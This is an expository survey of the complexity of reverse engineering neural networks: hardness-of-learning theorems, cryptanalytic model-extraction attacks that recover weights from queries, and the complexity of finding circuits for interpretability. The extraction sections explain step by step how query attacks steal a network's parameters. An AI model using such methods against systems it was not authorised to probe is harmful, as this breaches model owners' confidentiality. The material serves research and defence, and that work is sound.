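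Liu and Pass's theorem comes closest to showing that hard cases arise without anyone designing them, since it concerns completely random strings. But the share of hard strings it guarantees may be tiny, and it is not about systems that do anything useful.

Bogdanov and Rosen observe that candidates for one-way functions are plentiful, because any random process that is typically hard to undo can serve as one. A pseudorandom function needs much more internal structure, since it has to pass every efficient test. If a box's lamp were on 51 per cent of the time instead of 50, about 40,000 observations would be enough to show that it isn't random. An accidental mechanism would probably have some regularity of this kind. It could still be hard to reverse engineer, because a box can have one obvious regularity and hide everything else.

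Impagliazzo presumes that "real life" is not adversarial enough to solve intractable problems just to make things difficult for us. This is a reasonable guess about systems that nobody designed to keep a secret, but no theorem supports it. Whether evolution or neural network training ever produces functions that are hard to reverse engineer is an empirical question.

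## Recovering a neural network from its inputs and outputs

Researchers have tested this on small trained networks by trying to work out a network's contents using only its inputs and outputs. In most of the networks they have attacked, each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last step is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), written ReLU(u) = max(0, u). The neurons form layers, and each layer's outputs are the inputs of the next. The layers before the output layer are called hidden layers.

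An investigator may want to recover the network's weights or only to predict its outputs, and may be able to choose the inputs or have only random examples. Most of the hardness theorems are about prediction from random examples, while most of the practical successes are in recovering weights from chosen inputs, so the theorems and the successes often don't contradict each other.

### Fitting a fixed set of examples

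In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest considered a network of two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron outputs +1 or −1, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some choice of weights fits a given list of examples.

The proof translates a puzzle about splitting objects into two groups so that no set on a given list falls entirely within one group. Suppose the objects are 1, 2 and 3, and the sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The examples have one on/off input per object:

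- Input 000 is positive.
- Inputs 100, 010 and 001, one for each object, are negative.
- Inputs 110 and 011, one for each set, are positive.

Each hidden neuron makes a flat cut through the space of inputs, and the two cuts together must separate every negative example from the positive ones. A cut that removed both 100 and 010 but kept 000 would also remove 110, which is positive. Different neurons must therefore remove the examples for objects 1 and 2, and the same is true for objects 2 and 3. The only solution is to put objects 1 and 3 in one group and object 2 in the other. Six more examples rule out other ways for the output neuron to combine the cuts.

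This shows that finding weights for one particular network is hard, but prediction can be much easier. Suppose the output is positive when exactly one of the two hidden neurons is on. Fitting this network is also NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But each hidden neuron switches on or off where its weighted sum of the inputs changes sign, so the output depends only on the sign of the product of the two sums, u and v. Expanded, uv is a weighted sum of the inputs and of products of pairs of inputs. A single neuron that also receives these products can fit the data, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. With 100 inputs, this neuron has about 5,000 weights, while the original network has about 200. The 5,000 weights may not reveal where the original hidden neurons switch.

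### Predicting from random examples

Later theorems let the learner use any model that predicts well. Networks with one hidden layer are still hard to learn in the worst case because they can express simple logical formulas that researchers believe are hard to learn, as *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) explains. The weights in such networks encode a formula, so networks with random weights might be easier to learn.

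Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, show that networks can be hard to learn even when their weights are random. Their networks have n inputs and about log² n hidden neurons with random weights. The output is the sum of the neurons' outputs, limited to between 0 and 1. They prove that no efficient algorithm can learn most such networks under every distribution of inputs, assuming that random K-SAT formulas with many clauses are hard to tell from satisfiable ones.

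The proof makes a hard network look like a random one. Suppose a neuron has the secret weights 1 and −1. For the inputs 3 and 1, its weighted sum is 2. If we multiply the weights by random numbers, say 0.5 and 2, and divide the inputs by the same numbers, the weights become 0.5 and −2, the inputs become 6 and 0.5, and the sum is still 2. Someone with examples from the hard network can rescale the inputs without knowing the weights. Since the secret weights are all 1 or −1, and the multipliers are as likely to be negative as positive, the new weights look completely random. With several neurons, a random matrix replaces the multipliers. An algorithm that could learn random networks from any inputs could therefore learn the hard ones too.

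So no property shared by at least nine in ten of these random networks is enough to make learning easy under every input distribution. But the proof needs inputs tailored to the network's weights, large where the weights are small. A learner would encounter such inputs only if someone had chosen them after seeing the network.

Other work fixes the distribution of the inputs and lets an adversary choose the weights. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves that networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn to high accuracy when every input is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The proof assumes that learning with rounding, a problem that some proposed ciphers rely on, is hard.

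Chen and colleagues start with a rule on on/off inputs that is hard to learn, and build a network that applies the rule using only whether each input is above or below zero. A ReLU network's output can't jump from off to on, so it is unreliable when an input is very close to zero. A second part of the network detects these cases and suppresses the output. This part doesn't depend on the rule, so anyone with examples of the rule can give each on/off input a random size and calculate what the network would output. An efficient learner for the network would therefore also learn the rule. An earlier version of this technique needed two extra layers, and theirs needs one.

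For networks with one hidden layer, some cases are easy and others are open. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that such networks are hard to learn from normally distributed inputs if the outputs contain a small amount of random noise.

Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable*, reach the opposite conclusion for random networks with a fixed number of layers. For any distribution of inputs on a sphere, a polynomial-time algorithm can predict the outputs to within any fixed average error if the layers are wide enough. The decisive difference from the 2020 theorem is that the input distribution is fixed before the weights are drawn, rather than chosen by an adversary who has seen them. Unlike Chen and colleagues' theorem, this result is for random weights and a constant error.

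The proof replaces every ReLU with a polynomial. In a random network, the errors this causes stay small on average, so the whole network is close to a polynomial of fixed degree, which an algorithm can learn efficiently. The guarantee is weak in practice. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and an average error of 0.1, where a typical output has size 1, the general formula gives a polynomial of degree about 3.9 million, and the running time is the network's size raised to a power of roughly that magnitude. The bound is far better for some smoother activation functions.

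Small random changes to a network's weights don't make it easy to learn, and neither does randomness in very deep networks. Daniely and colleagues note that networks with two hidden layers remain hard to learn from normally distributed inputs after such changes, unlike the tensor problems that become easy. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) shows that random networks whose neurons output only +1 or −1 become exponentially harder to learn as depth increases. In its experiments, standard training methods could learn shallow random networks, but their success dropped sharply with depth.

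Neither theorem about random weights applies to trained networks. Training makes the weights depend on a set of inputs, but nobody picks those inputs to make the network hard to learn.

### Reading weights from bends

An investigator who can choose the inputs has a much more direct method. Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden neurons, and its output is

f(x, y) = 3 ReLU(x + 2y − 4) − ReLU(2x − y − 2).

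The investigator knows the layout but not the numbers. They hold y at zero and increase x. The output changes at a steady rate until a neuron switches on or off, and then the rate changes abruptly. Comparing the slopes in successively smaller intervals locates these bends quickly, at x = 1 and x = 4. Near each bend, the investigator also measures how the output responds to a small change in y:

| Value of x, with y = 0 | Slope in the x direction | Slope in the y direction |
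|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1 and 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Above 4 | 1 | 7 |

At x = 4, the slopes change by 3 and 6. Only one neuron switches there, and the other contributes equally on both sides and cancels out, so the switching neuron's weights are in the ratio 1:2. Its weighted sum is zero at the bend, so with weights 1 and 2 its bias must be −4. At x = 1, the slopes change by −2 and 1, which gives weights 2 and −1 and bias −2, though all three signs could be reversed.

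The bend alone doesn't determine the sign, because a neuron that switches off there can cause the same change in slope as one that switches on. The slopes at values of x below 1 do determine it. They are all zero, which would be impossible if either neuron or both were on there, so both must be off there and switch on as x increases. The changes in slope then give the outgoing weights, 3 and −1.

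Queries cannot reveal the scale of each neuron's weights or the order of neurons within a layer. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten leaves every output the same, and so does swapping two neurons in the same layer. A layer of 256 neurons has about 10^507 equivalent orderings.

Blum and Rivest's theorem does not rule out this method because the theorem concerns examples that are fixed in advance. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) make the same point about their own attack in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*.

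### Deeper networks

In a deeper network, a bend can come from any layer. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) tell the layers apart by following each neuron's boundary, the set of inputs at which the neuron switches on or off. In a network with two inputs, a first-layer neuron's boundary is a straight line. A later neuron's boundary turns a corner wherever it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, because the earlier neuron starts or stops influencing it there. If the two neurons are in neighbouring layers, the weight between them can be worked out from the sharpness of the corner.

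They prove that this recovers the architecture and the weights of almost every ReLU network in which the boundaries of connected neurons cross. If one neuron is always off when another is on, the weight between them cannot be determined from inputs and outputs, because a small change in it never affects the output. In experiments, their program recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

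In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) borrow methods from codebreaking. They recover the first layer, calculate its outputs, and then treat the rest as a network with one layer fewer. The main numerical problem is that errors grow from layer to layer. An error of one part in a million in the first layer becomes one in ten thousand in the second, and may prevent recovery of the third. They therefore refine each layer before recovering the next.

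Finding the signs is the main computational problem. The two-neuron example had only four combinations of signs. If each layer is sufficiently narrower than the one before it, the investigator can move one hidden neuron at a time and find its sign directly. Otherwise, Carlini and colleagues try all 2^w combinations for a layer of w neurons. There are about a million combinations for 20 neurons and about 10^77 for 256, although the number of queries stays manageable.

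Canales-Martínez and colleagues remove this search. They look for a small change to the input that changes one target neuron a lot and the others much less. The neuron's ReLU lets this change through to the output only if the neuron is on. They repeat the test at about 200 inputs and compare the average effects on the two sides of the neuron's boundary, because other neurons also affect the output. This works for most layers, but they use other methods for the first and last hidden layers.

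The table lists the network sizes that these and later papers report, and how much work each recovery took. In the later papers, the investigator sees only the predicted label, such as "cat", and not the numbers used to choose it.

| Work | Output seen | Network | Reported cost and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolnick and Körding's method, as tested by Carlini and colleagues | Numbers | 2 hidden layers, 210 parameters | 4.2 million queries; largest weight error about 2 × 10^−4 |
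| Carlini and colleagues | Numbers | The same network | 66,000 queries; largest weight error about 10^−11 |
| Carlini and colleagues | Numbers | 1 hidden layer, 100,480 parameters | 3 million queries, under an hour; output errors below 4 × 10^−8 |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Numbers | 8 hidden layers, 1.2 million weights | 32 minutes on 256 cores, for the signs only |
| *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) | Labels | Up to 100,000 parameters | Several hours on one core; equivalent behaviour |
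| *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) | Labels | 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons | All neurons except those that are never or almost never on; over 98% agreement |

The largest network in Carlini and colleagues' row took only about 30 queries per parameter, so recovering these small networks takes a modest amount of data. The practical attack on the 1.2-million-weight network was only a partial success, because it recovered the network's signs but not its weights.

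Full recovery can fall far short on harder networks. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) attacked two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The reconstructed models agreed with the originals on only 56.40 and 58.29 per cent of predictions, even though the program had access to the networks' internal activations and true parameters during the extraction stage. In their largest artificial network, the method recovered 51 to 57 neurons of the deepest hidden layer if the neurons were leaky ReLUs, which let a weak signal through when they are off, but none if they were ordinary ReLUs.

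The attacks also depend on how precisely the network calculates. They compare outputs for inputs that differ by tiny amounts, which usually takes 64-bit arithmetic. Many networks now run on 16-bit numbers, which have only about three significant digits in the common half-precision format. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that the existing polynomial-time attacks don't apply to the larger image-recognition networks it studies, partly for this reason. Smooth activation functions are another obstacle, because they have no bends. Charles Fefferman proved in 1994, as Canales-Martínez and colleagues recount, that perfect knowledge of the output still determines the weights of certain smooth networks, up to trivial changes, but his result doesn't provide a practical way to find them.

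### Seeing only labels

When only the label is visible, the investigator can find the decision boundary, where one label changes to another, but can't measure slopes directly. Suppose the two-neuron network outputs "yes" when f is above 3 and "no" otherwise. Its decision boundary runs partly along the line x + 2y = 5. At the point (1.8, 1.6), the boundary turns onto the line x + 7y = 13 because the second neuron switches on there.

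The corner reveals less than a bend in a numerical output. The true slopes on its two sides are (3, 6) and (1, 7), and their difference, (−2, 1), would reveal the neuron's weights. But the investigator can learn only the slopes' directions from the labels, 1:2 and 1:7, not their steepness. The difference could therefore point in many directions, so the investigator has to find another place where the decision boundary crosses the same neuron's boundary.

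A 2025 paper by Carlini and others claimed to recover deep networks in polynomial time. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes the claim because some neurons are on for almost every input, and finding inputs that switch them off becomes exponentially harder with depth. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) removes a different bottleneck, the work of grouping the corners that belong to the same neuron. This speeds up the attack by several orders of magnitude on fully connected networks and on LeNet-5, a small image classifier.

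*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* gets around some of the missing switches by using boundaries in the next layer. Its copies agree with the original networks on over 98 per cent of random inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The networks were trained on images of digits and clothing, which random inputs rarely resemble, so the figure doesn't establish how well the copies would classify real images.

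### Neurons that almost never switch

These problems have the same cause as the combination lock's difficulty. Suppose a neuron multiplies each of 30 inputs by a secret weight of 1 or −1, adds the results, and subtracts 29. If every input is 1 or −1, the neuron turns on for only one of the 2^30 possible combinations of inputs.

This lock is easy to find if the network accepts any numbers as inputs, because the neuron's boundary is then an infinite flat surface. Almost every straight line crosses that surface if extended far enough. Carlini and colleagues assume unrestricted inputs.

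Adding one layer makes the lock secure again. The expression ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1 limits x to between −1 and 1, so 60 neurons can limit all 30 inputs before they reach the lock. Each query then tests at most one pattern of signs, so any query method that must produce an exact copy of this network, which has only 61 hidden neurons, needs over a billion queries in the worst case.

As with the original lock, a model that ignores this neuron is almost always right. Chen and colleagues prove a stronger result, again for a learner who can choose any inputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers are hard to predict on average, even approximately, because they can compute pseudorandom functions. An earlier algorithm efficiently learns networks with one hidden layer from queries, but nobody knows how many layers it takes for the difficulty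 to appear.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues include neurons that almost never switch between on and off in their list of "unlucky events" that could defeat their attack. In their trained networks, they found some neurons that were always off but none that were always on. This evidence comes from a few image classifiers in which nobody had tried to hide anything.

### How many linear regions a network has

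A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into linear regions. Each region is a set of neighbouring inputs to which the network applies the same weighted sum, and it generally corresponds to one pattern of hidden neurons being on or off. Since each neuron is either on or off, a network with N hidden neurons has at most 2^N such patterns.

Depth can make the number of regions grow exponentially even along a single line. The two-neuron function 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. If a second layer applies the same function to the result, the output rises and falls twice, and each further layer doubles the number of pieces. Twenty layers, with 40 neurons in total, produce 1,048,576 pieces.

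This depends on carefully chosen weights. If we change the 2 and the 4 to 0.9 and 1.8, the first layer's output never exceeds 0.45, so it never reaches ½, where the next layer would fold it again. The network then has two pieces, no matter how many layers we add.

In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) found that ordinary networks behave more like the second example. They proved that networks with random starting weights have, on average, far fewer patterns than the exponential maximum. In their experiments, the number stayed low throughout training, even on tasks where more regions would have helped. According to Rolnick and Körding, Hanin and Rolnick also proved, under natural assumptions, that the number of bends along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

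The result about lines helps explain why the query methods work. An investigator who searches along a line through the input space of a typical 40-neuron network should find on the order of 40 bends, not a million.

However, the total number of regions is a poor measure of difficulty. Carlini and colleagues recovered a network with 784 inputs and 128 hidden neurons in under an hour, even though such a network generally has all 2^128 possible patterns, because it has more inputs than neurons. The investigator needs to see each neuron switch but doesn't need to visit every region. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* states that for a network with n neurons, n + 1 suitable patterns contain all the information about the weights, which means 129 patterns for this network.

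### What recovered weights leave unexplained

A successful attack produces a list of numbers, called weights, that make a network behave like the original. Gurushankar and Grover describe the weights as only the "source code". The network's developers had the original weights from the start, and they still may not know why it labels one photograph a cat and another a dog.

A copy with identical outputs may also react differently from the original when someone changes its parts. Suppose the original contains two identical neurons, and the copy replaces them with a single neuron whose outgoing weights are twice as large. The two networks give the same output for every input. But switching off one of the two original neurons removes half of their joint contribution, while switching off the copy's single neuron removes all of it. Someone who ran this experiment on the copy would therefore overestimate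 the importance of each original neuron.

Biswas and colleagues stress that agreement in predictions does not identify a network's parameters, so a copy that predicts well may have weights unrelated to the original's. For example, the single neuron with 5,000 weights can stand in for two hidden neurons, even though its internal structure is very different.

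## Finding circuits in a network whose weights are known

Interpretability researchers with full access to a neural network can run it on any input and switch off any neuron. To explain a behaviour, they look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that accounts for it. Neuroscientists look for circuits too, by silencing neurons in living animals.

### Silencing neurons in a brain

Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, imagines an experimenter with almost perfect access to an animal's nervous system, who knows the wiring diagram, can record every neuron, and can silence or stimulate any set of neurons. The animal has been trained to perform one task, such as recognising a smell, and each experiment shows whether it still performs that task.

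A set of neurons is a "degenerate circuit" if the behaviour survives when all other neurons are silent. A "vital set" contains at least one neuron from every degenerate circuit, so silencing it always abolishes the behaviour. Ramaswamy proves that six questions about these sets are NP-hard, including whether a degenerate circuit of k neurons exists and which single neurons are vital.

He concludes that answering them can take exponentially many experiments unless P = NP. But NP-hardness alone doesn't imply exponential growth. It also concerns the amount of computation rather than the number of experiments, and an experimenter with a complete description of the brain and unlimited computing power could simulate every experiment instead of performing it.

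Without a complete description of the network, the number of experiments needed can grow exponentially with the network's size. Suppose a behaviour depends on 30 neurons. It survives if more than 15 are active and fails if fewer than 15 are. With exactly 15 active, it survives for only one set. Finding that set can take about 155 million experiments, because each failed experiment rules out only one set of 15.

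Nobody could perform that many experiments on one animal. Ramaswamy compares the number of neurons in several species with the number of seconds they live, assuming one experiment per second. Most have more neurons than seconds, so he concludes that the feasible number of experiments grows more slowly than the number of neurons. A person has about 86 billion neurons and lives about 2.5 billion seconds. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and lives two or three weeks. Silencing every pair of its neurons would take about 13 hours, and every group of three 53 days.

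This limit prevents experimenters from testing neurons one at a time in most species, but a better strategy may need far fewer experiments. If a single neuron were enough for the behaviour and no other neuron mattered, repeatedly halving the set of candidates would find it among 86 billion in 37 experiments, though no real brain is likely to be that simple.

Ramaswamy acknowledges that his proofs concern the worst case. He worries that the hard circuits look simple, since they only turn a stimulus into a response, and he expects circuits with more complex functions to be at least as hard. That doesn't follow, because a circuit with a more complex function could have wiring that is easier to reverse engineer.

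Deciding whether a node in a Boolean network ever switches on is PSPACE-complete. Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, prove that it is just as hard to decide from a wiring diagram, without experiments on the animal, whether a pulse to an input neuron ever makes the output neuron fire. This holds even if each neuron only compares a weighted sum of at most six inputs with a threshold, and all weights come from a small fixed set.

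Finding the smallest degenerate circuit is at least as hard as deciding whether the output neuron ever fires. Suppose no connection runs directly from the input neuron to the output neuron. If the output never fires in the full network, those two neurons alone behave the same way as the full network, so the smallest circuit has two neurons. If the output ever fires, the circuit needs at least one more neuron. We can therefore tell whether the output ever fires from the size of the smallest circuit.

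This difficulty comes from feedback loops. Many artificial networks have none, so a single pass through the layers gives the output. In these networks, the remaining difficulty is choosing the right neurons.

### Types of circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, dispute a common belief among cognitive scientists that full access to artificial networks offers a shortcut to understanding. A more detailed analysis followed from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. It covers multilayer perceptrons, which are loop-free networks of ReLU neurons like those in the previous section, with outputs of 0 or 1. Its main types of circuit are:

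- **Sufficient circuit:** a set of neurons that gives the same output as the full network when all other neurons are removed.
- **Minimal sufficient circuit:** a sufficient circuit with no smaller sufficient circuit inside it.
- **Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit:** a sufficient circuit with at least one known neuron whose removal changes the output. Other neurons in it may be superfluous.
- **Ablation set:** a set of neurons whose removal from the full network changes the output.
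- **Patching set:** a set of neurons that controls the output in the following sense. If these neurons take the values they have for input y, and all others take the values they have for a different input, the network gives its output for y.
- **Necessary set:** a set that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, like a vital set in a brain.

Each question has a local version, about one input or a short list of inputs, and a global version, about every possible input. The global version can be harder because checking a proposed circuit may require comparing it with the network on every possible input, and 100 on/off input variables give 2^100 of them. Problems of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and is probably larger. A related class, coNP, contains problems where a single counterexample, which can be checked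 quickly, proves that the answer is "no".

The table summarises the results. Under a standard assumption, W[1]-hard and W[2]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable in quantities such as the network's depth and the size of the requested set.

| Task | Local version | Global version | Small depth and small set | Approximating the smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | W[1]-hard | ruled out |
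| Minimal sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | NP-hard | W[1]-hard | open |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | polynomial time | open | – | – |
| Ablation set of limited size | NP-complete | NP-hard | W[1]-hard | ruled out |
| Patching set of limited size | NP-complete | NP-hard | W[2]-hard | ruled out |
| Quasi-minimal patching set of any size | polynomial time | open | – | – |
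| Necessary set of limited size | NP-hard | NP-hard | W[1]-hard | ruled out |

"Ruled out" here means that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest set, or arbitrarily close to it in percentage terms. For sufficient circuits, the proof doesn't exclude an algorithm that always finds a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

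Two other tasks are easier. A polynomial-time algorithm can find neurons that respond strongly to one list of inputs and weakly to another by running the network on both lists. For a single input, checking whether the output stays the same no matter which k neurons are removed from a given group is coNP-complete, but it is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the group.

### Why a small circuit is hard to find

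The proof for sufficient circuits translates the clique problem, which asks whether a population contains k people who all know one another. Suppose there are five people, A to E, and the pairs who know each other are AB, BC, AC, CD, DE and AE. To find out whether three people all know one another, we build a network with 13 neurons:

1. One input neuron switches on five "person" neurons.
2. Each of six "pair" neurons switches on if both of its people are on.
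3. The output neuron switches on if at least three pair neurons are on.

We then ask for a sufficient circuit of at most eight neurons for the input 1. It must contain the input neuron, the output neuron and three pair neurons, which leaves room for at most three person neurons. Three pairs involve only three people if those three all know one another, as A, B and C do. Otherwise they involve at least four people, and the circuit needs at least nine neurons. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore solve the clique problem quickly.

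This network has four layers, one input, one output, and weights of 0 or 1, however large the population, and the circuit's size depends only on k. Finding k mutual acquaintances is W[1]-hard, so keeping all these quantities small doesn't make the search fixed-parameter tractable. An algorithm can always try every set of the allowed size, but with 1,000 neurons there are about 2.4 × 10^19 sets of eight.

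The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the total number of neurons, or in depth and width together, but only because an algorithm can then try every subset of neurons. A network of 100 neurons has about 10^30 such subsets.

The network in this example outputs its input unchanged, so the difficulty does not come from what it computes. An investigator could describe its behaviour perfectly and still be unable to find the smallest circuit.

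### Why a quasi-minimal circuit is cheap

A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit:

1. Put the neurons in any order and consider removing them one after another. With no neurons removed, the output is right, and with all of them removed, it is wrong.
2. Test the network with half of the neurons removed. If the output is right, continue with the second half of the sequence, and if it is wrong, with the first half.
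3. Repeat until a working network and a failing one differ by a single neuron. The working network is the circuit, and that neuron is one it can't do without.

The method needs about 20 tests for a network with a million neurons. It works even if removing more neurons sometimes repairs the output, because it only has to find one place in the sequence where the output changes from right to wrong.

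The answer may be useless, though, since the search returns the entire network if the output neuron comes first in the order. Adolfi and colleagues suggest choosing the order with a heuristic, such as one based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each neuron.

They use quasi-minimality to explain the mixed results of an automated method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. The method tests components one at a time and removes those whose removal has little effect on the output. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in the table, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such circuits can contain many superfluous components and can fail on inputs that nobody tested.

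*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes two more grades between quasi-minimal and smallest. Its example is a network with two on/off inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. The output is on if an odd number of parts are on. Part 1 copies x₂, parts 2 and 3 copy x₁, parts 4 and 5 are on if exactly one input is on, and part 6 is always off. Parts 2 and 3 cancel each other out, as do parts 4 and 5, so the output equals x₂.

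| Grade | Condition | Example | Tests needed with n parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing a certain part breaks the circuit | Parts 1 to 5 | About log n |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 | Up to about n² |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 | About n, under a condition |
| Smallest | No working circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 | Exponential if one tries every subset |

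The condition for subset-minimal circuits is that adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. An investigator can then go through the parts once, removing each one that the circuit works without. One pass is enough because a part that was needed when the circuit was larger is still needed at the end. The example network doesn't meet this condition, since part 1 works alone but parts 1 and 2 together don't.

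Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter test of circuits can guarantee the condition. The test requires a circuit to keep working whatever values the removed parts take within their reachable range. If a removed part is added back to the circuit, it therefore only takes values that the test already covered.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

The six-part network has five subset-minimal circuits. One is part 1, and the others pair part 2 or 3 with part 4 or 5. All five give the right output for every input, so comparing outputs can't show which one is the real explanation. Judging by part 1, the network copies x₂, but judging by parts 2 and 4, it reads x₁ and then corrects it by checking whether the inputs differ.

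Even the smallest circuit may not be unique. If ten people all know one another, the clique network has 57 neurons and 120 circuits of eight neurons, one for each group of three people. Almost any search would find one. Adolfi and colleagues note that such redundancy makes circuits easier to find but leaves the investigator with competing explanations. Counting the sufficient circuits of limited size for a given input is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

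Experiments on animals have produced similar ambiguity. Ramaswamy cites one study in which animals performed a simple movement task without the motor cortex, and another in which animals used their whiskers to detect objects without the barrel cortex, the region that receives signals from the whiskers. Researchers had thought these regions were crucial for such tasks. The experiments show that the rest of the brain contains a circuit sufficient for each task, but not that intact animals normally use it.

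Adolfi and colleagues say that current methods for finding circuits in artificial networks often give conflicting results. This could mean that a network has several valid circuits or that some of the methods are wrong, and the conflict alone doesn't show which.

### Explaining decisions by their inputs

An investigator could instead ask which inputs explain a decision, without looking inside the network. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard such questions are to answer for three types of model. In one example, a system rejects a paper submitted to a journal. The author might ask for the smallest change that would get it accepted, or for a "sufficient reason", a set of features that guarantees rejection whatever the paper's other features are.

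| Question | Decision diagram | Single neuron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the decision? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing features lead to acceptance? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

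A single neuron is easy to explain because each feature adds a separate amount to its total. To find the fewest features that must change to reverse the neuron's decision, an algorithm ranks the features by how much they support the decision and changes the top ones first. In a multilayer network, however, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others.

Counting exactly is hard for a single neuron, but an efficient algorithm can approximate the number to any desired accuracy. Under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for multilayer networks.

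Barceló and colleagues also prove, under a less familiar assumption, that the smallest change is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. Their measure of difficulty accounts for small changes being easier to search for. But Adolfi and colleagues show that even with just one hidden layer, finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard.

In the preprint *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studies when an input can be discarded without changing any decision. A single pair of cases that differ only in that input and lead to different decisions shows that the input matters, but showing that it doesn't matter requires ruling out every such pair. Simas proves that deciding whether an input can be discarded is coNP-complete when a compact circuit describes the system.

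One of the preprint's tests uses a classifier of handwritten digits whose input consists of 16 image blocks with four possible values each. Eleven blocks are enough to preserve every decision on 510 test inputs, but 15 are necessary to do so on all 4.3 billion possible inputs. Simas could verify this without running every input because the classifier is a decision tree whose branches can be compared, a shortcut that isn't available in general for multilayer networks.

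If every combination of input values can occur, exactly one smallest set of inputs preserves all the decisions. With internal parts, by contrast, several circuits can tie for smallest. The smallest set of inputs may also not be unique if some combinations never occur. For example, if two sensors always agree, either one is enough.

### Circuits with proven guarantees

Interpretability researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit's output stays close to the network's on every input in a small region around each sample. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with shared inputs. A verification program calculates a limit on the difference between the two outputs.

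The paper compares this method with ordinary sampling on four small image networks, using 100 batches of inputs for each. The circuits consist of neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the others.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proven | Time, sampled | Time, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
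| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

More than half of the sampled circuits failed in every case. The proven circuits all hold by construction and are only slightly larger, but they took thousands of times longer to find. The guarantee also covers only small regions around the samples.

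Whether a circuit keeps working also depends on the values researchers give the removed parts, which they often set to zero or to their averages. Only 33 to 63 per cent of circuits found this way kept working when the removed parts could take any value that occurs within the region. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs can't yet handle the most advanced models.

### How the cost of heuristics grows

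For large language models, researchers use faster methods without such guarantees. The most direct method changes one connection at a time and measures the effect on the output. A model with 24 measured locations of 768 neurons each has about 163 million possible connections between neurons at different locations, so testing each one is impractical.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of avoiding this. EAP-ig uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the changes together, from two forward passes and one backward pass through the model for each text. The paper's own method, CircuitLasso, runs the model forward once for each text, then uses linear regression to predict each neuron's activity from that of a few neurons at earlier locations.

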